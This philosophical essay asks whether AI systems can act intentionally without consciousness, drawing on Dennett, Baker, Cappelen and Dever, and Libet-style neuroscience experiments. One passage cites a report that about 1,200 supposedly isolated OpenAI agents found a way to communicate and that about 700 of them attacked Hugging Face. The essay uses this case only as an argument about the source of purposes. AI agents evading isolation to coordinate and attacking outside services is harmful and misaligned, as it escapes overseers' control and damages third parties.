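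The backup program gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose the file it deletes is both the oldest and the largest in the folder. To find out whether the program picks files by age or by size, we can add a larger but newer file and run it again. If it still deletes the old one, it picks by age. Searle would say that this aspect exists only for whoever interprets the test. But the program would have responded differently to the two files even if no one had run the test, so it is hard to see what the interpreter contributes.

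### Dennett's reply: human purposes are derived too

In the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*, Daniel Dennett observed that many people think a map of Dublin has only derived intentionality, or aboutness, while their own thoughts have it originally. One way to defend machines against Searle is to argue that a computer's intentionality isn't derived either. Nanay (2006) considers this argument increasingly promising because some successful AI systems have acquired impressive capacities without relying on built-in routines. Dennett argued, more surprisingly, that human intentionality is derived too.

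Dennett's intentional stance is part of the background. He illustrated it in 1981 with imaginary Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy some wine. A human observer predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martians make the same prediction through a vast calculation about particles and can't see how the human managed without one. According to Dennett, they have missed a pattern that is really there.

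This example also counts against the claim that nothing is left over once the computation has been described. The Martians' physics leaves out nothing physical, but they can't learn from it what the husband is doing or why. Similarly, a complete account of the backup program's computation might leave out the fact that the program is trying to free space.

Critics object to rooting intentionality in a stance that we are free to adopt or not, and Jonathan Bennett remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that much of this criticism has been intemperate. Dennett can answer that we choose only whether to look for the pattern, not whether it is there. A more serious difficulty is that such patterns are very common. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but few people believe that it wants anything. Dennett was content to count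 the thermostat as an extremely simple case. Anyone who isn't will want a further condition on having a purpose, and original intentionality is an obvious candidate.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacked that condition with the example of a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and it releases a can. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. But if someone ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, coins that it can't distinguish from quarters, then an American quarter causes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Whether its state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" depends on what people use the machine for.

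Few people would object to calling the drink machine's intentionality derived, but Dennett's next example is harder to dismiss. A woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century can only get there by sleeping in a hibernation capsule. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, so she builds a robot to carry it, look for energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it will have to set subordinate goals for itself. It will also have to deal with other sleepers' robots, some of which will compete with it for fuel while others may be worth cooperating with. It may even take up projects that do her no good. On the view Dennett opposed, its purposes are still only derived, because she built it to keep her alive.

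Dennett then pointed out that Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't foresee the world any better than the sleeper can, and they build bodies with brains that set goals as they go along. So if the robot's purposes are merely derived from the sleeper, human purposes are merely derived from genes.

One weakness of this comparison is that the sleeper wants to reach the twenty-fifth century, but genes don't want anything. Nobody can derive a purpose from something that has none, so an objector can say that human purposes are original because nobody had them before humans did. Nanay also argues that Dennett misunderstood how natural selection works.

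But if, as that answer implies, human purposes came from a process that had no purposes, then an original purpose doesn't need a special source, and it is hard to see why a process that begins with somebody's purpose couldn't produce one. Parents sometimes have a child because they want someone to take over the farm. When she grows up and milks the cows, she does it on purpose. The objector will say that the parents didn't write her desires into her, as a programmer might. That is a real difference, but it concerns how much control the makers kept, not where the purpose first came from.

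### How much of the purpose does the maker supply?

Susan Wolf imagined a perfect android whose programmer stays connected to it and has complete control, deciding its responses from moment to moment. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, compares the android to a remotely operated vehicle on the ocean floor. The operator is doing whatever the android does, so the claim that a machine's purposes are borrowed is plainly right for machines like this.

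The notes then consider a machine that someone programs and leaves alone. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, uses string and pulleys to make a gun fire when anyone opens his door. Later he builds R2D3, an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends and adds people whom Ted greets normally at the door. The regular postman falls ill, and R2D3, working just as Ted designed it to, kills his replacement. The notes' verdict is that Ted belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital and that the robot, like the gun on a string, belongs on the scrap heap. They generalise from this case, with each premise meant to hold necessarily:

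1. An agent has original agency.
2. Anything that someone designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine is something that someone or something designed and programmed.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

According to this argument, a program that learns gets its agency from whoever rewards it, and a program that evolves gets its agency from whoever directs the evolution. If one program writes another, the second program's agency still comes from a human, but less directly.

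Sheepdogs make the second premise hard to accept. Breeders have directed their evolution for many generations and trainers reward them for obeying, but a collie that circles behind a stray ewe does so on purpose. The notes don't explain why a machine's designer takes away its original agency when a dog's breeder does not. The verdict on R2D3 doesn't explain it either, because it is about whom to detain, and a dog that bites someone may well mean to, even though nobody would send it to a psychiatric hospital.

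An article from The Conversation, republished by the Australian Computer Society in November 2026, applies the borrowed-purpose claim to language-model agents. It accepts that these agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals while completing a task. But it argues that humans set the goals that ultimately drive them, and that apart from those goals the sub-goals are "literally meaningless", just as running past a defender in football is meaningless without the larger goal of scoring. It also argues that perceiving and thinking are things a being does towards a goal. It concludes that a system without goals of its own has no mental states, and so no conscious ones, and that whatever the agent does is a human or a group of humans acting indirectly.

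This argument reverses the missing-ingredient claim. Its premise is that the machine has no goals of its own, and its conclusion is that the machine isn't conscious. Using each argument to support the other would be circular.

The author has to show that the widest aim of an intentional action must be the agent's own. The football example doesn't show this, because it assumes a player who already cares about winning. Running past a defender does depend on the aim of scoring, but that aim comes from the rules of football, and the player still runs past the defender on purpose, just as the office worker who follows her manager's priorities deletes a backup on purpose. Anscombe found that ordinary intentional actions depend on wider aims in this way, so the dependence can't show that an action is unintentional.

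Human instructions also leave a lot for the agent to fill in. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, and that an agent is useful partly because they can give it just an end goal.

An agent may fill in the details of its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) recounts how some 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, after which about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI's staff may be responsible for the attack, as an owner may be for her dog's bite. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is misleading to say that people at OpenAI did it through them. If the attack had a purpose, the humans supplied at most the wider aim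 that it served. An objector who denies that it had any purpose needs a reason other than that the purpose was borrowed from humans.

This doesn't settle whether the agents were conscious, nor does it need to. Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher interviewed by Nautilus, thinks such systems can be cognitively extraordinary "without having the beginnings of an inner life".

Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland make a more cautious version of the claim in their book *The Emergent Mind*. According to Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), they write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals belong "largely" to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. These qualifications limit the claim to present systems, and Suri thinks engineers could someday build goal systems into AI.

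A better argument in the Conversation article is that a genuine agent has goals because it cares about things, and that caring grew out of the processes by which living bodies keep themselves going. An ant seems to care about its own life, whereas an AI agent is unlikely to care about anything independently. A hunger striker deliberately acts against the processes that keep her alive, but the author could reply that she can have goals only because her mind developed out of those processes. If this is right, present software is not a genuine agent, no matter who set its goals, though an artificial form of life might be. The argument still needs an explanation of why only a living thing can have the states that make an act purposeful.

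Others doubt that present systems lack such states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey several philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions in them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that ordinary practice gives us some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to these models, though further evidence could overturn that reason. It recommends greater caution in ascribing phenomenal consciousness.

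### Baker's argument from the first person

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, didn't rely on who gives a machine its goals. Her argument has three premises:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, a being must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

She regarded the first premise as true by definition. She took her account of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend is to be disposed to think and endorse thoughts such as "I shall do A". He called the content of such a thought a *practition*. When Jones thinks "I shall go home", the thought tends to make him go, whereas the prediction that Jones will go home only describes him. The thought needn't be put into words; a lecturer can intend to arrive on time without telling herself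 that she will.

A first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, and not just as someone who fits a name or description. When Oedipus ordered people to find the killer of Laius, he did not think of the killer as himself, because he did not know that he had killed Laius.

Baker's main example is J. Johnson, a New York multi-millionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he forgets who he is and barely makes a living on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Each belief can occur without the other, so his belief about himself can't be the same as his belief about J. Johnson. Baker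 thought that the same would hold for any other name or description, which is what she meant by "irreducible".

She granted machines more than many critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that they have internal states with propositional content, so that a computer can, in a weak sense, think that 2 + 2 = 4. She defined self-consciousness by the capacity for first-person thoughts, without mentioning what they feel like, so her argument concerns self-consciousness rather than felt experience. A being that felt pain but couldn't think of the pain as its own would fail her test, while a philosophical zombie might pass it.

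Baker argued that machines lack the first-person perspective because programs consist of rules, and no rules turn information into first-person thoughts. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was the killer. No amount of third-person information about someone compels that person to conclude that it is about them, and people draw this conclusion in such varied circumstances that Baker considered it futile to look for rules. She added that an inference to a first-person belief seems to need an earlier first-person belief as a premise, so inference can't have produced the first such belief.

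That last point is plausible, but it applies to people too. A child doesn't come to think of herself as "I" by inferring it from facts about a girl with her name. If people acquire the ability without a rule of inference, the absence of such a rule doesn't show that a machine can't have it. The way engineers connect the machine's parts might partly take the place of a rule. A disk sensor wired to the backup program can signal that the disk is full without identifying whose disk it is, and the program will still free space on the right disk.

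Baker's other evidence is about how machines use the word "I". A woman who complains of heartburn may be wrong that it is heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose discomfort it is. Baker contrasted her with a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Suppose Q's disk is 90% full and R's is 20% full. When a question about Q's disk calls for a third-person answer, Q correctly prints "Q's disk is 90% full". When it calls for a first-person answer, Q always prints "My disk is 20% full", giving R's figure as its own. Baker took this to show that a computer's "I" is just another name, which can refer to the wrong thing.

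But Q might just be a badly built machine. The example shows that printing "I" isn't enough for first-person thought, which few people would dispute. Young children sometimes say "you" when they mean themselves, and nobody concludes that they mistake their own hunger for someone else's. The immunity to error that Baker describes belongs to the thought rather than to the word, so a machine's misuse of "I" is weak evidence about whether it could have such a thought.

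She also proposed a more useful test. To have a first-person perspective, a machine would have to be able to be in situations like J. Johnson's, which we can't fully describe without saying "he himself". She thought no computer could be. A refrigerator that defrosts itself is just defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself, and she thought the same was true of a computer that scans itself.

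A slightly more elaborate backup program seems to be a counterexample. Suppose it runs on server 14 and reads a report that server 14 is almost full. It has no record of which server it is running on, so it files the report and carries on. Later it looks up its own server number and immediately begins to delete old files. The program already had the information that server 14 was almost full, but it lacked the information that it *itself* was on server 14. Baker could answer that an engineer can describe the change without the word "itself", as a new entry in a table. But a neuroscientist might one day describe how J. Johnson recovered his memory as a change in his neurons, and that wouldn't show that he has no first-person perspective. Either the program passes Baker's test, or the test requires less than self-consciousness.

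Baker's remaining step was to argue that intention requires first-person thought. If Jones intends to go home, he must think of himself as the one going home, and not just of someone who happens to be Jones. Even if Jake intends that Dan go home, Jake intends that he himself do something to make Dan go, such as telling him to. Intentions also require first-person beliefs. Woodrow Wilson couldn't have intended to make the world safe for democracy without believing that he himself could influence other nations, or while believing that his own future was already fixed regardless of what he intended.

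Baker concluded that machines can't act intentionally at all. On this view, they can't lie, because lying requires an intent to deceive, and they can't try to avoid mistakes or be malevolent. They also can't assert, ask or promise, since these are intentional actions.

Her remarks about dogs make this conclusion hard to defend. She held that dogs do things intentionally although they can't entertain propositions and so can't formulate the thoughts that full agency requires. If so, a being can do something intentionally without thinking "I shall do A". Her premises might show that a machine can't be a full agent, but not that it can't do things intentionally in the way a dog does. To rule that out, she would need to name something that dogs have and machines lack. Felt experience is the obvious candidate, but she doesn't argue that intention depends on it. Propositional content can't be the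 difference, since she denies it to dogs and grants it to machines for the sake of argument.

### Can an agent do without first-person thought?

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that Baker's stated premises are too weak to support her title's claim that computers can't act. If machines merely happen to lack a first-person perspective, it follows only that they are not agents now. She needs the premise that they necessarily lack one. As Berkich reconstructs it, Baker's argument depends on a claim about programming, that a machine operates only by applying rules to separate pieces of input, and on the further claim that nothing operating this way can be self-conscious.

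Berkich questions whether intention needs an irreducible first-person perspective. He doesn't claim that machines are conscious, which he thinks would be a daft thing for a roboticist to say at this point. On Davidson's account, someone acts with an intention if a pro-attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way, and "I shall do A" isn't among the conditions. Baker could object that the belief brings the first person back in, because the agent has to believe that by doing one thing *she herself* will do another. Berkich replies that the agent may only need a belief that is in fact about itself, which requires self-representation but not self-consciousness. The backup program that had looked up its server number would meet this requirement, if it has beliefs at all.

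Berkich also argues that first-person thoughts would take too long. A caveman faced with a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. This is a poor objection to Baker, because on Baker's view an intention is a disposition and doesn't require the agent to rehearse a thought.

Baker later moved some way towards her critics. According to Berkich, she came to distinguish a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and other animals also have. A dog that wants a bone digs where it remembers burying one. It reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and on Baker's later view this is enough for minimal agency. In 2008 she also denied that being made for a purpose is a deficiency in artefacts, which removes one obvious reason for denying them the kind of agency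 a dog has. But she didn't explain how a child gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, so it remains unclear what would stop a machine from doing the same.

Berkich also criticizes her picture of programming. He compares it to a wind-up toy car whose route is set by whoever cuts the notches in a plastic disk. But many machines gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or run programs that evolved or that other programs wrote. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they built maps and chose routes by comparing obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone must still show that a computation can amount to a belief or a desire.

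The rovers are a better reply to the borrowed-purpose claim than to Baker. She held that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person belief, and a sensor could just supply more of that information. *Baker's Argument*, a set of teaching notes on her paper from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, argues that she should have asked whether small, precise procedures can produce a first-person perspective, not whether a programmer can write one. The notes concede that nobody knows the answer, but allow a presumption against machines because the question is part of the apparently intractable problem of machine consciousness. That presumption seems too generous to Baker, because her definition of a first-person perspective requires thoughts with a certain content but does not require those thoughts to feel like anything.

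Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, go further and deny that action requires first-person thoughts at all. For example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am in danger" and wants not to be shot. Cappelen and Dever's explanation does not use "I". François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table.

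To explain why François's belief leads François to act and not somebody else, they propose a model in which each agent has an inventory of actions that he can perform. The agent has many third-person intentions, most of which match nothing in the inventory and lead to no action. When one does match, he acts. They claim only that an agent could work this way, not that people do, but a single possible case is enough to refute the claim that action *must* involve first-person thought.

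Cappelen and Dever invent other cases to show that the inventory isn't essential. In one, a god moves François under the table whenever he believes that François is in danger and wants him not to be. In another, an absent-minded executive called Jeeve Stobs has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one, so he needn't know where he or the refrigerator is. A critic may doubt that François and Stobs are the ones acting. Cappelen and Dever consider whether François and the god act together, and answer that the god could be less like a second agent and more like the force that sustains all causes.

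J. Johnson's amnesia suggests a stronger objection. Suppose that François has forgotten who he is. He believes that François is about to be shot and wants François to be safe, so he looks around for someone to warn. If a mechanism in his brain matched his wish to his inventory and sent him under the table, he would be astonished to find himself there. His belief and desire would have been reasons for the movement and would have caused it, as in the case of Davidson's climber, but he wouldn't have ducked on purpose. For a being like François, knowing that he is François does seem to matter.

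It may not matter for every machine. If engineers build the backup program so that its commands act only on server 14, a stored goal of freeing space there will always lead to the right deletion, and the program will never need to find out where it is running. Unlike François, it can't look for another server to warn. Cappelen and Dever's model fits this program better than it fits people, provided that the program's goal is a desire and its information a belief. Nobody can yet assume that the program has desires and beliefs, though Cappelen and Dever can assume it of François.

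## Human action with little or no awareness: experiments since 1983

Experiments on people can test two assumptions behind the objection. People uncontroversially have desires and beliefs, so these tests don't require first settling whether machines have them. The first assumption is that an act is intentional only if a conscious intention leads to it. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* attributes a version of this to causal theories of action in general, though Davidson's theory doesn't require it. The second, which should hold for brains as well as chips, is that intention plays no part in an act that executes the result of a computation.

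### The readiness potential and the clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports the experiment that began the modern debate. Six college students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds and, after moving, reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that other researchers had discovered in 1965 and that comes before voluntary movements. The shift is hard to pick out in a single trial, so a computer averaged 40 movements at a time.

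Five of the students produced usable data. The averages were as follows, in thousandths of a second (ms):

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in series without planning | 535 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student becomes aware of moving | 86 ms |

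The readiness potential began about 350 ms before the reported wish to move, even when every movement in a series felt spontaneous. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

In the last row of the table, the students report noticing their movements before their muscles became active, which is a reason for caution about the clock. When the experimenters applied a faint pulse to the skin at a known moment, the students reported it about 50 ms too early on average. Correcting for this error moves the wish even closer to the movement, so it doesn't support the idea that the conscious wish starts the movement. But the correction covers only errors in timing sensations, and nobody can independently check when a wish began. According to *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*,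 the clock's settings also change the time that people report.

Even if the timings are right, they weaken the first assumption less than people often suppose, because the wish still came before the movement. *The performance of mind* adds that the students had consciously decided to flex their fingers when they agreed to do the task, before any readiness potential began. Only their awareness of the exact timing came late. In Bratman's terms, they had already consciously adopted a plan.

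A less famous result is more relevant. Three of the five students said a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had noticed no urge beforehand. These movements were presumably still intentional, since a student asked why she had moved could have answered that the experimenter wanted her to. But there were few of them, and the students described them only after finishing a series of 40 movements, by which time they could have forgotten a brief urge.

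Libet and colleagues allowed that consciousness could still stop an act. Their student participants remembered cancelling some urges to move, and the 150 to 200 ms between wish and movement left time for a veto. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) asked people to choose freely between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly. Earlier brain activity predicted decisions to hold back too, so a veto may also begin unconsciously.

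The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further and argued that conscious intentions are only previews of our actions and do not cause them. His evidence was that people's sense of having done something does not always match what they did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this evidence is compatible with conscious intentions usually causing the actions they precede. If Wegner were right, though, an advocate of the missing-ingredient claim would have to accept either that nobody acts intentionally or that an act can be intentional even though the conscious intention contributed nothing to it.

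### Predicting choices from brain scans

The students in the 1983 experiment chose only when to move. In a 2008 study, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues let people choose between a left and a right button while a scanner measured changes in blood flow in their brains. Up to 10 seconds before people were aware of having decided, activity in their prefrontal and parietal cortex carried information about which button they would press. The Psychologist reported that activity in the supplementary motor area predicted the timing of the press up to five seconds ahead.

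Predictions made ten seconds ahead were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin. One would expect this if the early activity merely inclined people towards one button, so the result is weaker evidence against conscious choice than the ten-second lead suggests. In a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they did not know where the final decision is made or whether a person can still reverse what her brain has prepared.

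### How noise can produce a movement

The readiness potential need not reflect a decision. Suppose a woman has agreed to press a button at some unplanned moment, and a mechanism in her brain, which psychologists call an accumulator, keeps a running total of small, random inputs. She presses the button when the total reaches a bound of 10.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +3 | +2 | −1 | +4 | +3 |
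| Running total | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

The total crosses the bound at the fifth sample, and she moves. If the last two inputs had been −4 and +1, the total would have ended at 1 and she would not have moved. The total after the third sample is 4 in both cases, so nothing has been decided yet, but an observer who knew how the first case ended might see the early rise as the start of a decision.

Experimenters make a similar mistake when they average the recordings. They keep only the stretches that end in a movement, line them up at that moment and look backwards. In each of these stretches the total ends at the bound, and totals close together in time tend to be similar, so the average climbs steadily towards the bound even though the inputs were random. The average leaves out the stretches in which the total rose and fell again without reaching the bound, because no movement marks them.

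Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, worked this out with an accumulator that also leaks. If the total in the example loses a tenth of its value before each new input, it stands at only 9.2 after the fifth sample and the woman goes on waiting. In their model, the activity *x* changes in each small step of time Δ*t* by

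(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push from the general demand to move fairly soon, *k* is the rate of the leak, and ξ is random noise, scaled by *c*. With the paper's values, *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, the push and the leak balance when the activity, *x*, is 0.22, which is below the bound of 0.298. So the push alone would never produce a movement. It holds the activity fairly close to the bound, and a movement starts when noise carries the activity over it.

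They chose these values to match how long people waited before moving. The same values also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely, even though they had not adjusted the model to fit it.

In the model, the activity is always wandering, so it will sometimes be near the bound when a person isn't about to move. This led to a new prediction that a sudden signal at such a moment should get a quick response. Schurger and colleagues interrupted people with clicks at random moments and told them to press the button as fast as they could. In the fastest third of the responses, the voltage had already been drifting in the negative direction before the click, although nobody could have known when the click would come. The experimenters discarded the few trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

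Libet's group had anticipated a model of this kind in 1983. They replied that something would have to bias the random walk when the readiness potential begins, so the brain would still initiate the act unconsciously. That reply doesn't work against this model, because the push is present from early in the trial and the readiness potential has no real starting point. Still, Schurger and colleagues claimed only to have shown that the readiness potential could reflect noise, not that it does.

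Later work mostly supports them. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* cites evidence that the voltage becomes more negative before only about two-thirds of individual movements and more positive before the rest. In *Probing for intentions*, people could report whether they were preparing to move, but the early readiness potential was the same size whichever answer they gave. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the potential marks an unconscious decision that later becomes conscious.

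However, noise may not fully explain the brain activity that precedes an action. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, mice pulled a lever for water whenever they liked. The experimenters could predict a pull three to five seconds ahead, and they found changes in brain activity that seemed more structured than random fluctuations.

### What makes this more than executing a result

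According to the accumulator model, the woman's brain adds up numbers, compares the total with a bound and executes the result. Step 4 of the objection fits this process just as well as it fits the backup program. But she plainly pressed the button on purpose, so if the model is right, an act can be intentional even though it executes the result of a computation.

Her act is intentional because of how the accumulator came to be close to the bound for this movement: she had agreed to make it, and she could have called it off. Crossing the bound can't be what makes it intentional, since an involuntary twitch might also occur because a noisy signal in a nerve became strong enough. Schurger and colleagues describe the goal of the task as bringing the accumulator close to the bound, while chance settles the exact moment. They give the example of someone reading a newspaper who has put a cup of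 coffee within reach. Noise may explain why she picks it up now and not half a second later, but she still drinks the coffee on purpose.

A program could be set up the same way. Suppose the backup program has a stored goal of freeing space and uses a random number to choose among several equally good moments to do it. The randomness wouldn't make the deletion an accident, because the stored goal explains why the program was set to delete something. The objection that the woman adopted her goal consciously and the program did not repeats the missing-ingredient claim.

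### Choices with something at stake

*Action fluency and conscious intention* cites a definition of voluntary action whose features include that the agent is conscious of the action, that it is spontaneous, and that it is directed at a goal or responsive to reasons. Flexing a wrist at a random moment is spontaneous, but there is almost no reason to do it at one moment instead of another. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the scanner study's authors, acknowledged this limitation, saying that decisions such as which house to buy can't easily be studied in a scanner (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment*, 2010).

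In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) studied choices made for reasons by showing 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, people pressed a key to choose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screen and the movement were the same in both conditions, but the choice affected the donations only in the first.

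Participants took an average of 2.33 seconds to make deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary choices, which is close to chance. The experimenters found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but none before the deliberate ones.

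The evidence that the signal is absent before deliberate choices is weaker than the evidence that it differs between deliberate and arbitrary choices. The result for deliberate choices was inconclusive when the experimenters used a baseline from before the charities appeared, and moderately favoured a true absence when they used one from just before the movement. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a significant downward slope in voltage before arbitrary choices, and 5 showed one before deliberate choices.

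The accumulator model explains why reasons should matter. Suppose the woman from the earlier example strongly prefers one charity, and her preference adds 4 to every input in its favour. The inputs become +7, +6, +3, +8 and +7, and the total passes 10 at the second sample. With a preference that strong, she would nearly always choose that charity despite the noise. Her decision is still the result of a computation, and is no less mechanical than an arbitrary choice, but the computation now depends on what she values.

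This experiment removes a piece of evidence against conscious control, because a signal that is missing from deliberate choices can't show that people make them unconsciously. It doesn't show that experience helped to produce those choices, although it is sometimes taken as evidence for such control. Maoz and colleagues measured how a decision depends on values, and the backup program's decisions also depend on its scores.

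### Guidance without awareness

People in all these experiments knew what they were doing, but the case of a woman known as DF shows that people needn't know everything that guides their actions. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged part of her visual cortex and left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues showed her a slot that they could rotate. She couldn't say which way it was tilted, or turn a card in her hand to match it. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to nearly the right angle as she reached out.

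Milner and Goodale concluded that one visual pathway supports conscious perception, which DF had lost, while another guides movement. Thomas Schenk argued in 2012 that feedback from touch explains some of her success in grasping objects. Milner and Goodale dispute this.

DF posted the card on purpose, and information she couldn't report controlled the angle of her hand. So the guidance that Frankfurt thought essential to action doesn't have to be conscious in every detail. But DF consciously intended to post the card. Her case is more like that of Davidson's carbon copier, who makes ten copies on purpose without knowing that he is succeeding, than like acting with no conscious intention.

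Absent-minded driving looks like a purer example. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance driver who "comes to" and realises that he has driven many miles without being aware of what he was doing. He must have seen the road in some sense, since he stayed on it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes it as familiar that people drive without being aware of every time they brake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most automatic actions of this kind as routines that serve a larger goal, such as getting home, that the driver is conscious of at some point.

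Armstrong's driver may instead have experienced the road and forgotten it at once. Afterwards, neither he nor anyone who questions him can tell which happened. An agent can also guide an act skilfully when it isn't the one she intended. For example, a woman who means to stop at the chemist's may miss it unintentionally and drive all the way home out of habit, braking and steering perfectly well.

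Davidson considered a cook who, without thinking about it, adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste. On his view, the act is intentional if the cook would have reasoned from his attitudes to the act had he been aware of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers would accept that *all* our actions could be like this.

### Sleepwalking and R v Parks

Sleepwalkers seem to carry out entire actions without knowing it. Early one morning in May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep and drove about 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. He killed his mother-in-law with a knife and badly injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people.

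Parks had no apparent motive and had got on well with both of them. Medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking throughout the attack and that sleepwalkers don't act voluntarily. His defence was automatism, the legal term for behaviour that the person's mind does not control. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R v Parks* (1992).

This case supports the objection more than any of the experiments does. Parks must have responded to bends and junctions, so his behaviour was flexible and guided in the way Frankfurt described. The court nevertheless held that he hadn't acted voluntarily. An objector can say that if complex, well-guided behaviour isn't intentional in a sleepwalker, it isn't intentional in an unconscious machine either.

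But a sleepwalker lacks much more than experience. He usually can't recognise people normally, remember his commitments, weigh what he is doing against his other plans, or give a reason if asked. These failures of access consciousness might be enough to explain why the act wasn't intentional. Sleepwalkers may also experience something, since some adults remember dreamlike scenes that fit what they were doing. A backup program that checked a deletion against all its other stored goals would have an ability Parks seems to have lacked that night, whether or not it felt anything.

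### Goals that people don't know they have

The best evidence against the first assumption would be a person who pursues a goal without being aware of the goal. John Bargh and colleagues claimed to have shown this in 2001. They exposed people to words connected with achievement, such as "strive", and then gave them a demanding task. These people did better than others who had seen neutral words, apparently without knowing that they were trying harder. Some psychologists concluded from such experiments that people perform most actions without conscious control.

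The findings have not held up well. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the achievement experiment with 98 people and found no effect. They found none in a second attempt with 66 people either, despite adding a five-minute delay that was supposed to strengthen it. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues had repeated another of Bargh's experiments, in which people walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. They found the slowing only when the experimenters expected it. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues did find a small average effect of such words on behaviour, but unpublished failed experiments can inflate such averages.

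Even a reliable effect might not show that people had acquired an unconscious goal, since a word might make them work faster only by making them more alert. At present this research is weak evidence against the objection.

Older work on self-knowledge supports the more limited claim that someone can act for a reason and be wrong about which reason it was. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people sincerely gave reasons for their behaviour that couldn't have been the real ones. They concluded that people often work out their reasons by interpreting themselves, much as an observer would. They didn't conclude that reasons never cause actions, and their review has methodological problems of its own.

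### Lapses in beings who are otherwise conscious

An objector can accept all these findings. DF, the driver and the students are conscious beings, and at most part of what they did happened outside their awareness. In Semler's terms, the cases concern whether an agent needs consciousness to exercise a capacity on a given occasion, not whether it needs consciousness to have the capacity at all. Even if a conscious being can sometimes act intentionally without awareness, it doesn't follow that a system that has never been conscious could act intentionally.

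This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the experiments prove that a machine can act intentionally, because none of the experiments involved a being without consciousness, and no experiment on people could.

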